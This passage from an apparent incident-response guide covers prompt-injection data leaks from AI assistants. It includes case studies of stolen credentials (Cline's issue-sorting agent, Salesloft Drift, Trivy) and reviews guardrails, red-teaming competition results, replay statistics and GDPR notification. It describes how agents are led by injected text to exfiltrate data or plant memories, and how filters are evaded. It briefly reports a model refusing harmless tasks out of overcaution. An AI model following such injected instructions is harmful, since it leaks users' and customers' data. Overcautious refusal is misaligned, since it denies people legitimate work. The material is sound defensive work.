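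Sometimes nobody has a full copy of the stolen credential. Many services show a fingerprint or the last few characters of each key, and responders can compare these with whatever record they have of the stolen one. They should do this before deleting anything, because keys with similar names are easy to confuse.

In step 5, the source of each request is often the best clue, because a company's server normally connects from a small set of addresses. During the Drift incident of 2025, Salesloft's *Trust Center* told partners to treat any successful use of a Drift token from outside its published addresses as suspect. This check is less useful for an employee who travels. It fails if the attacker made the agent itself use the credential, because those requests come from the usual address. Investigators must then compare the provider's log with the trajectory log and look for requests that can't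 be traced to a user's question.

The search should also cover anything the attacker may have created with the credential, such as new accounts, extra keys or rules that forward email. These can give the attacker access after the original credential stops working. Anything found goes on the list, and the process starts again for it.

### Immediate revocation or an overlap

In a routine rotation, engineers prevent an outage by creating the new credential and switching every system to it before revoking the old one. After a theft, keeping the old credential active gives the attacker more time, and an attacker may need little. When a thief copied the text of Cloudflare's customer-support cases in August 2025, the final transfer took just over three minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

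Whether to revoke a stolen credential immediately or leave it active until its replacement is working depends on what the attacker could do with it in the meantime and how much harm an outage would do. Immediate revocation is justified in nearly every case for a credential that can publish software, read customer records or create accounts. Delaying revocation is easier to justify for a key that reads only public data, or for one that keeps a hospital system running. Even then, responders should be able to monitor how the key is used.

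Instead of revoking the old key immediately, responders may be able to restrict it to known addresses or remove its most dangerous permissions while engineers switch systems over. They may also be able to cut off only the attacker. A post on the AWS security blog recommends blocking the particular user's sessions rather than deleting the role or denying it all access, which would lock out everyone who needs it. This works only if the logs identify all the attacker's sessions. If responders aren't sure they do, blocking the whole role is worth the disruption.

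Preparation shortens the period when the old and new keys both work. If six services use a key and one engineer needs ten minutes to update each, this overlap lasts an hour. Six engineers working at once could finish in ten minutes, provided somebody has already listed where the key is used. An organisation without such a list tends to discover that it missed a service when that service stops working, which makes people reluctant to revoke anything.

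### Cline: the token that nobody had revoked

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that had reached five million installs. Its developers publish it as a code editor extension and as a command-line program, Cline CLI, available through npm, a public registry of software packages. The theft of its publishing credentials is the best-documented criminal case connected with prompt injection, because the company and the researcher who found the flaw published detailed accounts.

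On December 21, 2025, the developers added an AI agent to sort GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that people submit. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue, and that the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, could run commands on its host machine. The issue's title went straight into the model's prompt, so an attacker could write a title that made the agent run the attacker's code.

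The agent's job had few permissions and couldn't change Cline's source code. Apart from a restricted GitHub token, the only secret it could directly access was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could replace files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and so run code with access to the publishing credentials.

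Despite their name, the "nightly" credentials could also publish production releases. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, points out in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the two extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, not to one product, so a token for test versions could also publish the real extension. The npm token covered a single package, but Cline used that package for both test and production versions. A list of credentials that covered only the issue-sorting job would have missed all three tokens.

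Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on January 8 and 18 and on February 7, but received only what looked like an automated ticket number. He had confirmed the attack only on a copy of Cline's repository. While waiting, he checked the public records of Cline's nightly jobs and found unusual failures between January 31 and February 3. They matched the traces of a cache-tampering tool he had published, so someone else may have broken in before the flaw was public.

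He disclosed it on February 9. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable jobs and then began to rotate its credentials, which was the right order. It replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces. For npm, somebody deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's token page for the organisation, but the page didn't list the exposed token and showed no active tokens.

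The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had rotated all its publishing credentials and that "Any previously issued tokens are revoked and no longer valid." It had also audited every release since December 21, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorised ones.

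The audit showed that nobody had yet published anything with the stolen token, but it couldn't answer the question the anonymous email had raised, which was whether the token still worked. A single harmless request with the token would have answered that.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI. Its only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source AI assistant, alongside Cline. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to the times in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. By then people had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to a StepSecurity figure in The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw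 installations that day.

This time Cline revoked the right token. It wrote to Khan about his earlier warning: "You were right, and we should have investigated that more carefully".

The damage was small because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, which isn't malicious, and the release didn't start its background service. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, thought the attack looked more like a prank than a serious attempt and saw no need for users to change their own credentials. With the same token, the attacker could have published code that stole developers' passwords. Cline describes the exposure window as small, which is true of the release, but the token stayed valid for eight days after the company first tried to revoke it.

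The attacker's entry route is inferred, since neither account identifies the issue that carried the injected text. Khan writes that it is unclear whether the person who tampered with the cache got in through the issue-sorting agent, though he considers that the most obvious path. Cline's post-mortem also explains the incident this way, and no other route has come to light.

After the release, Cline extended its audit to February 17 and to four distribution channels. For the two extension marketplaces, the team matched every version to a tagged copy of the source code and a record of an authorised publishing job. For npm, it downloaded the packages from the original exposure window and compared them with the source code file by file. It found that the main program in version 2.3.0 was identical to the one in the last legitimate release. It also checked the JetBrains plugin, which had separate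 credentials, and the changes to the source code. It found nothing unauthorised apart from version 2.3.0.

Cline removed the AI issue-sorting jobs and stopped using the cache in any job with publishing credentials. It replaced its long-lived npm token with short-lived credentials. Staff who rotate a credential now have to test it or match its fingerprint instead of relying on a management page. Cline was also setting up a formal process, with deadlines, for handling vulnerability reports, and had asked outside firms to examine its build systems. The reporting process might have helped the most, because it could have led Cline to fix the flaw in January.

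### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, hundreds of customers

Cline had to revoke its own tokens, but a supplier of an AI assistant may hold tokens for hundreds of customers' systems. A 2025 theft from one such supplier, Salesloft, showed how revocation works on that scale. Salesloft owns Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites and can connect to their customer databases and email. Mandiant, which investigated the theft for Salesloft, found that the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, moved on to Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to customers' other software. Salesloft doesn't attribute the theft to prompt injection.

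From August 8 to 18, the attacker used those tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which many companies use for sales and support records. The attacker mainly wanted more credentials, and searched the stolen text for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake.

On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce, so administrators had to reconnect Drift by hand. A supplier can revoke tokens for every customer at once, without waiting for each of them to act.

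The first revocation was too narrow. Salesloft initially said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. If an attacker has reached a store of credentials, it is safer to assume from the start that all of them were stolen, even if only one kind has been misused.

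Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which only the customer could revoke, at the service that issued them. Salesloft asked these customers to revoke their keys and create new ones. An organisation that receives a notice like this should check which of its connections use API keys, because the supplier's assurance about OAuth tokens doesn't cover them.

Revoking the tokens didn't remove the attacker from Salesloft's systems. Mandiant's final summary dates the intrusion from March 22 to September 5, so it ended more than two weeks after the first revocation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the attacker created at least one new user account in early September, probably as a way back in, though the account showed little activity. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites, and restored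 it on September 16.

After the supplier revoked the stolen tokens, its customers still had to find and replace any credentials in the stolen data. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, first heard that the theft affected it on August 23, three days after Salesloft had revoked the Salesforce tokens. The attacker had copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases, where customers sometimes paste keys and passwords. Cloudflare wrote tools to scan the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use. It could not replace credentials that other companies had issued, so it told customers to change any they had ever shared in a support case.

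Cloudflare also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and reconnected each with new secrets, which it now changes weekly. This was broader than the evidence required, since investigators had linked the theft only to Drift. But the attacker had read internal correspondence that might have contained other secrets, so a company that can tolerate the interruption has good reason to do the same.

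Customers can't count on being notified. The software company Elastic wasn't notified, but it investigated because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce data was safe and that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email.

### Trivy: new secrets within reach of an old one

The attack on Trivy showed what can happen when responders replace credentials one at a time. Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that many companies run automatically whenever they build software. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated jobs on GitHub to steal a powerful access token. Aqua's account doesn't mention prompt injection.

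The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and rotated its credentials. On March 19 the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool, so companies that had changed nothing began running the attackers' code. The code stole credentials and then ran the usual scan, so the output looked normal.

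Aqua Security says only that the first rotation wasn't fully comprehensive. OSV's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), explains that the team didn't revoke all the credentials at the same time and that the process took a few days. Meanwhile, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials as the team created them.

Suppose a team has credentials A and B, and A can read the store where the team keeps B. If the team replaces B on Monday and A on Wednesday, an attacker who stole A has two days to use it to read the new B. The attacker would then still have access after both original credentials stopped working. Testing the old credentials wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would fail. The team has to revoke A before it creates the new B, or put the new B somewhere A can't read.

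The vulnerability record describes this as a possibility, and neither source confirms that it happened. The attackers might instead have kept a credential that the team overlooked. Revoking everything before creating replacements is worthwhile either way, because it lengthens the outage but adds no work.

The team detected the March 19 attack and removed the malicious files within hours. Three days later, the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions through another distribution service, Docker Hub, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Aqua, which had by then brought in the incident-response firm Sygnia, describes this second return as proof that the attackers had regained access after the initial containment. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems, were affected.

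Aqua advised everyone who might have run the malicious version to replace every secret that the affected jobs could reach, so each victim had to make its own inventory of those secrets. Attackers were already using npm publishing tokens from those jobs to spread malware through other packages, so slow rotation at one company could lead to theft at another.

### What short-lived credentials leave exposed

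Cline and Aqua both decided to rely less on long-lived credentials. Instead, a program can request a credential when it needs one, and the credential expires soon afterwards. Such a credential is workload-bound if the issuer gives it only to a particular program or job.

When a job to publish a Cline release starts, GitHub now confirms to npm which job is running and which repository it belongs to. npm accepts the release if these details match the job Cline has approved. Nobody has to store a long-lived npm token, so an attacker can't find one in a settings file months later. npm also attaches a signed record that links the release to its source code and the job that built it.

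Giving a credential a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a copy. The people who took Dragos's planted AWS keys tested them hours later, when a one-hour credential would already have expired. Short lifetimes also make recovery easier, because expired credentials don't need to be revoked. But "short-lived" can mean very different durations. AWS gives 12 hours as an example of a long session, which is plenty of time to copy a customer database.

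Automated theft further reduces the benefit of short-lived credentials. The malicious Trivy code collected secrets from a running job and sent them off before the scan began, so even a credential that lasted a few minutes could have reached the attackers while it still worked. The code searched the job's memory and the cloud's internal addresses, where temporary credentials are found.

An attacker who controls the approved job doesn't need to steal a credential. If Cline's release job still loaded a cache that someone had tampered with, npm would accept the job's request because it came from the approved job, and the release would have a genuine signed record. Short-lived credentials can't prevent this attack, but Cline's decision to stop using the cache in publishing jobs protects against it. Responders to such an attack have to stop the job or withdraw its approval, because it can keep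 requesting new credentials for as long as it runs.

Token expiry does not prevent an agent from following instructions injected through a hostile document, because the agent acts with its own valid access and gets a fresh token each session. Limits on the agent's tools can prevent this. Connectors that use OAuth may also pair an access token that lasts an hour with a refresh token that lasts for months, so the refresh token's lifetime is the one that matters to a responder.

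Old credentials can also keep working after a company adopts new ones. Plate found that Cline had already set up publishing with short-lived credentials before the attack, but apparently hadn't switched off publishing with traditional tokens, which the attacker used. Automated monitoring spotted the unauthorised release partly because it lacked the signed record that a recent test version had and came from a different publisher account. A company that adopts short-lived credentials should disable the older method at the same time, then check that the service rejects an old token.

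## Reviewing and tightening the guardrails

New credentials don't fix the weakness that let the data out. Until the team changes the application, only the emergency blocks from the first hours protect it. Most of those blocks are too broad to keep because they switch off functions people need, so the team has to decide which to make permanent, which to lift and what should replace the ones it lifts.

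A guardrail is a control outside the model's training that checks or limits the model's inputs, outputs or actions. To review the guardrails, the team can trace the injected text through the application and check each control that could have stopped it. A filter may have missed the text because it checks only what users type, in which case it needs wider coverage. If it did process the hostile document but scored it as harmless, it needs better rules, or the application needs a limit elsewhere that doesn't depend on the filter.

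In the earlier support assistant example, an attacker submitted a ticket containing an injection. The assistant read the ticket in 60 sessions and sent data to the attacker's address in at least 22 of them.

### Controls on what the model reads

**The input filter** estimates whether text on its way to the model contains an injection. It is usually a trained classifier that scores each text and blocks those above a threshold. Its log should show whether it scored the ticket. If it didn't, the team should run it on retrieved documents and tool results as well as users' prompts. If the ticket scored just below the threshold, the team can lower the threshold or retrain the filter on the ticket. A lower threshold also blocks more harmless text, and an attacker may still get past the revised filter by rewording the instruction, as with EchoLeak's email.

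**The source filter** determines which documents the application may retrieve for whom, based on their origin rather than their wording. In the example, it let a stranger's ticket into other customers' sessions. The team could restrict each session to tickets from the customer it concerns, but staff could then no longer ask the assistant whether other customers have reported the same fault. Filtering by origin also fails when hostile text arrives under a trusted name, for example when an employee forwards an email or, as in the Rovo attack, uploads a guide found online.

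### Tool permissions and approvals

**Tool permissions** determine which functions an agent can call and how much each can reach. The team can use the trajectory log to find which tool carried the data out, then check a month of ordinary sessions to see how often anyone needed it. If support sessions almost never open web pages, the team loses little by removing the page-opening tool. Cline went further and removed its issue-sorting agent. If the team can't remove a tool, it can limit what the tool returns. An order lookup that returns only the delivery date leaves less to steal than one that returns the customer's full record. Either change can fail if another tool has the same ability, as happened with Rovo's web-search setting.

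Some products also compare each tool call with the user's request. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that scores how likely a call is to conflict with the user's goal and flags the call if the score exceeds a threshold. In its example, the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent looks it up. The call scores 0.1, below the threshold of 0.7. Such a check would probably flag a support assistant that opened an unknown website. It is less likely to help when the data leaves through an action the user requested, such as a reply to a customer.

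**The approval step** determines which actions need a person's consent. The log should show whether the assistant asked for consent and, if someone consented, what they saw. A message that reads only "Open this page?" gives the user no reason to refuse. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a more useful message. When the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the user sees that information and must confirm, or the system blocks the transfer.

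OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking. Asking the user for approval can also fail when the data is encoded, because a user can't recognise a customer's address in a string of random-looking characters.

### Controls on what leaves

**The output filter** checks the model's output before it reaches a user, a browser or a tool. The team should check what form the data took when it left. If an answer contained an API key in plain text, the filter needs a rule for that key format. If the data was in a link or image URL, the application can stop displaying external links and images. Exact text matching fails when the model encodes or rewords the data, and a filter that checks only the visible answer misses data in tool calls.

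**The egress allowlist** names the outside addresses the application may contact and blocks the rest. If the application had no list, the team can build one from the services its tasks require. If it had one and the data still got out, the team should find out which entry let it through. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address can miss the real destination. Lists can also include unsafe sites. Willison noted that the default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public site that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there.

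The request may also come from a machine the allowlist doesn't cover. Chat apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor warns that data can therefore leave as soon as an agent posts its reply, even if nobody clicks the link. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own allowlist wouldn't have stopped it.

OpenAI now applies a narrower test to the pages ChatGPT opens. A crawler with no access to users' conversations collects public web addresses, and the assistant may automatically open only an exact address that the crawler has already found. An address with a customer's data attached will normally be new, so the assistant has to try another site or show the user a warning. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, attacks have become more complex, but the problem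 isn't solved. The check also doesn't block hostile instructions on a page that is already public.

### The memory-write rule

A memory-write rule determines what an assistant may save for later sessions. If investigators found a hostile memory entry, they should check which session it came from and what the assistant had read in that session. In CoSnitch, a request to summarize a web page was enough to plant such an entry.

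The strictest fix is to block memory writes in any session that has read text from outside the organisation. A milder one is to save only what the user typed and asked the assistant to remember. Both prevent the assistant from saving some useful information, such as a supplier's new delivery terms. The milder rule fails if the user pastes in hostile text and asks the assistant to remember it. Neither removes existing entries, so the team still has to clean the memory. Labelling each entry with its source would make that easier next time.

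Teams can overlook memory because broader security settings may not affect it. For example, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's outside connections but doesn't change how memory works.

### Limits that hold when the model is deceived

Input filters and tool-call checks both estimate whether something is malicious, and can be wrong. Attackers who keep adjusting their text have bypassed a wide range of published defences, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) report.

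A structural limit blocks an action regardless of what prompted the model to attempt it. It removes one of the three conditions for theft, such as the ability to send data out. It is therefore the better repair after a theft, provided the organisation can accept the loss of function.

| Limit | What it blocks | What users lose | How data could still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating outsiders' text from private data | Injected text in a session that can open private data | Answers that need both kinds of material | A summary carries the instruction from one session to another |
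| CaMeL-style data-flow control | New steps that injected text adds to the agent's plan | Some tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads | One agent passes hostile text to another as an instruction |
| Fixed egress list | Direct contact with unlisted addresses | Open web research | A listed service forwards the request |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025 that divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against a security policy.

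Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Priya. The privileged model plans the task by writing a short program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails the result to Priya. If the notes contain an instruction to copy in an outside address, the privileged model never reads it, so the plan has no step for that address. The injected text can still make the summary false. It could also change the recipient if the plan takes the address from the notes, unless a policy forbids sending private data to an address from an untrusted source.

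The same paper describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in systems where a lead agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the model has to plan how to handle a tool's results before it receives them, so developers must describe the format of those results in advance.

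Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL's protection. The lead agent could include text from a database in its instruction to a second agent, which then treated that text as a trusted request. In tests of 949 attacks on each model, an average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. None succeeded after the researchers made the agents pass untrusted data through a separate channel. The tests used no policies on where data could go, so the results are better evidence about hijacked plans than about data leaks within a legitimate plan.

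Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well in tests by suppressing what an agent reads, but fail when a task requires the agent to act on it, such as by following a configuration file. Some defences that control an agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as the unprotected agent, and others refused complex tasks too early to be useful.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode shows how a strict limit can make a commercial product less useful. It switches off features by fixed rules, which don't depend on the model recognising an attack (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. They lose the Deep Research and Agent modes, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or display images from the web. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page states that data could still leave through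 connected apps or newly discovered techniques. In company workspaces, the mode doesn't disable apps automatically, so administrators have to choose which ones remain available.

An organisation could apply such limits only to staff who handle personnel files and leave web research available to everyone else.

### What tests of defences found in 2026

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared several of these controls. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an AI attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and used the replies to improve the next ten. The researchers tested nine set-ups and stopped the longer tests at the first severe leak or after 500 rounds.

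| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Input filter combining fixed patterns and a classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| System prompt ranked above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules repeated at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 |

The two set-ups with an output filter had no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks. The test's design partly explains this result, because the filter blocked answers containing text from the system prompt and the scoring counted a leak only if it found matching text in the answer. The researchers acknowledge that both would have missed an encoded or reworded secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

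They also tested the combined defences without the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 produced a leak, but the scores were too low for any to have included a secret. Several weak defences therefore worked much better together than any one did alone, which makes the case for the output filter less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion. An output filter is still a good repair when the team can list the exact secrets to protect. It helps much less with customer records, which a model can easily paraphrase. The attacker in this study was a user typing prompts, so the order in the table may not hold for indirect injection.

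A larger test focused on indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with several AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, with at least one success against each model.

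*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages real attackers usually lack. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

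A team considering a switch of models would benefit from choosing one with a 0.5% attack success rate over one with 8.5%. But even the lowest rate means one success in every 200 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that applications also need defences in their architecture.

### Learning from a single attack

An incident gives the team at least one example of an attack that worked. The team needs a filter that detects related attacks as well as that exact text, because an attacker can easily reword the text.

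*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem for jailbreaks. The researchers took one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques and had a language model write variants in the same style but with different harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per technique. They then used the variants and a set of harmless prompts to build five kinds of defence.

An input filter retrained on this material worked best. It cut the success rate of new attacks using the same techniques by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks using altered versions, such as requests in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. The researchers set the filter's threshold to refuse about as many requests as before, and refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Fixed text patterns also worked well on the original techniques but did noticeably worse on altered ones.

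Most of the benefit came from the variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the single examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the variants.

The models in that study are now old, and nobody should expect the same factors for indirect injection. Peng and colleagues also note that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, because defenders must notice an attack before they can learn from it. A single theft of customer records can be serious, so a retrained filter is best used alongside a structural limit.

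Later work uses AI to find attacks in advance. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red (2026), in which an attacking model repeatedly tries to hijack a defending model, and the results help make the defender more robust. Few organisations can train a model that way, but most can generate variants of the attack they suffered. They should do so in an isolated environment and keep some variants out of the filter's training material, to test it on attacks it hasn't seen.

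### What a clean replay proves

After changing a rule, the team can replay the incident in an isolated copy of the application with fake data. It should test the old rules first. Of the 60 sessions in the support example, 55 had complete egress logs, and 22 of those (40%) sent data to the attacker. If the old set-up never leaks in the test, the copy probably differs from the real application in some important way, and a clean result with the new rules would not show that they work.

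A single failed replay is weak evidence that a fix worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition, and many failed the second time on the same model. An attack that works half the time will fail a single replay half the time, even if nothing has changed.

Suppose the team runs 300 replays with the new rules and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent replays is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out at that level:

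(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of replays. An attacker with 200 independent tries at a 1% success rate has this chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

| Replays with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | Over 99.9% |
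| 140 | 2.1% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The first two rows match published results. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on two recent models, and none in 40 attempts to reproduce well-known attacks. The results are encouraging, but the samples are too small to show that such attacks are rare enough to ignore.

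An attacker may get more tries without doing anything further, because each session that reads the hostile ticket is another try. In the example, 60 sessions read the ticket in a week. If each try had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak that week would be about 45%.

Real tries aren't fully independent or equally likely to succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports on five kinds of attack that succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every try had been independent and had a 57% chance of success, the average would have been almost 100%, so some attacks must have remained difficult however often the testers repeated them. The 87% therefore illustrates how repeated exposure raises the risk, but it isn't a forecast.

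The upper bound also applies only to the texts the team replayed. In the same tests, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the model, while a new one written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Replays should therefore include variants with different wording, document types and exit routes. The team can test a structural limit without the model by sending a harmless request to a forbidden address from the agent's environment and checking that the request fails.

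### What false alarms cost

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an application handles a million requests a month, 20 of which contain an injection. The filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests:

- True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19.
- False alerts: 999,980 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000.

Only about one alert in 527 is a real attack. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alert, the month's alerts take more than 330 hours. If the filter blocks flagged requests automatically, about 10,000 legitimate requests fail, and the filter still misses one attack.

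Sending the flagged requests to a second filter with the same error rates would leave about 18 true alerts and 100 false ones. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but both may well misclassify an email about prompt injection.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, tested existing filters on 339 harmless texts containing words that often appear in injections. Accuracy fell to around 60%, meaning the filters wrongly flagged about 40% of the texts. The researchers trained their own filter, also called PIGuard, to rely less on single words, and report that it outperformed the best existing model by 30.4%. The test set was deliberately difficult, so the error rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

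In an outside test on emails, 21% of the texts PIGuard flagged were harmless, a precision of 0.79 (*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai blog). A filter from Deepset caught every attack, but 36% of its alerts were false (*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*). Precision falls as attacks become rarer, so both filters would probably be less precise in a normal inbox.

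Models can be overcautious too. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in a simulated workplace built to test prompt injection, possibly because it associated the setting with attacks.

The team should decide what an alert does before choosing the filter's threshold. A sensitive filter is acceptable if an alert only removes outside links from the answer or turns off web access for that session. If an alert locks a customer out, the filter needs a far lower false alarm rate.

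### Releasing the change

The team should release the new rule in stages and keep the emergency block in place until the rule works, because a rushed rule can break the application or fail to stop the leak.

1. **Replay the incident and its variants.** The test should use the same model version, system prompt and tools as the live application. If the supplier later updates the model, the team should run the replays again.

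2. **Test on harmless traffic.** A week of past requests will show what the rule would have blocked. The sample needs some difficult cases, such as security newsletters and the team's own incident report, which may quote the injected text. It should also include tasks that depend on any tool the team has restricted. The test copy needs the same protection as the original.

3. **Run the rule in shadow mode.** The rule checks live requests and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. This exposes problems that last week's traffic didn't contain. It gives no protection, which is another reason to keep the emergency block.

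4. **Release it in stages.** The team might begin with 5% of requests, then move to 25% and finally all of them. In the example with 20 attacks in a million requests, a 5% share would contain 50,000 requests and, on average, one attack. A staged release can therefore show whether the rule disrupts people's work, but it can't show whether the rule stops attacks. Only the replays test that.

5. **Set a rollback condition in advance.** The team might agree to withdraw the rule if it blocks more than 0.5% of ordinary requests in a day, or if an urgent function stops working. It should also agree what will replace the rule. Going back to the old settings would reopen the leak, so the safer choice is to restore the emergency block while engineers repair the rule.

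If a supplier runs the assistant, the customer may be able to change only the connectors, tools and users' permissions. It can still test those settings with harmless requests and ask the supplier what else has changed. Whoever runs the assistant, the team should record what changed and when, because if another leak is discovered, investigators will need to know which rules were active when it happened.

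## Deciding whether and whom to notify

The period for reporting a leak usually starts while investigators are still counting the affected sessions, long before new guardrails are ready. Several laws can apply to one leak, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is worth examining in detail because it covers all kinds of personal data and nearly every industry.

The GDPR distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that runs an assistant for its own customers is normally the controller, and the supplier that hosts the assistant or its model is usually a processor.

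### When a leak is a personal data breach

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure or access. If an injected instruction makes an assistant send customers' tickets to an attacker, that is a breach because the attacker had no right to receive them, even though the assistant had permission to open them.

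A leak is a personal data breach only if the data relates to an identifiable person. Support tickets nearly always do. A product formula doesn't, but a contract may still require the company to tell a business partner about its loss. A stolen API key for a company's server usually isn't personal data either, but there is a personal data breach if the attacker uses the key to open customer records.

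The definition lists disclosure and access separately, so a breach doesn't require proof that data left the system. An attacker who signs in with a stolen password and reads customer records has gained access without authority, even if the logs show no download.

A session is harder to classify if the assistant read both the injected text and private data, but a complete log shows no transfer. The assistant reads such data every day with the company's authority, and no outsider saw it, so the company has a good argument that no breach occurred. The argument is weaker if the injected text made the assistant open files that the user's request didn't call for. Even then, the risk to people would normally be low if no data got out.

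If the log is missing, the company can't tell whether data was disclosed. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022), issued by the body that brings together the EU's national data protection regulators (EDPB), discuss a similar problem with a lost, unencrypted USB stick. The owner may never learn whether anyone read the stick, but must still treat the loss as a breach because the data is gone. A suspected theft by injection is different because copying a ticket leaves the original in place, so the company needs other evidence of a breach, such as transfers in related sessions.

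### Flaws that nobody is known to have used

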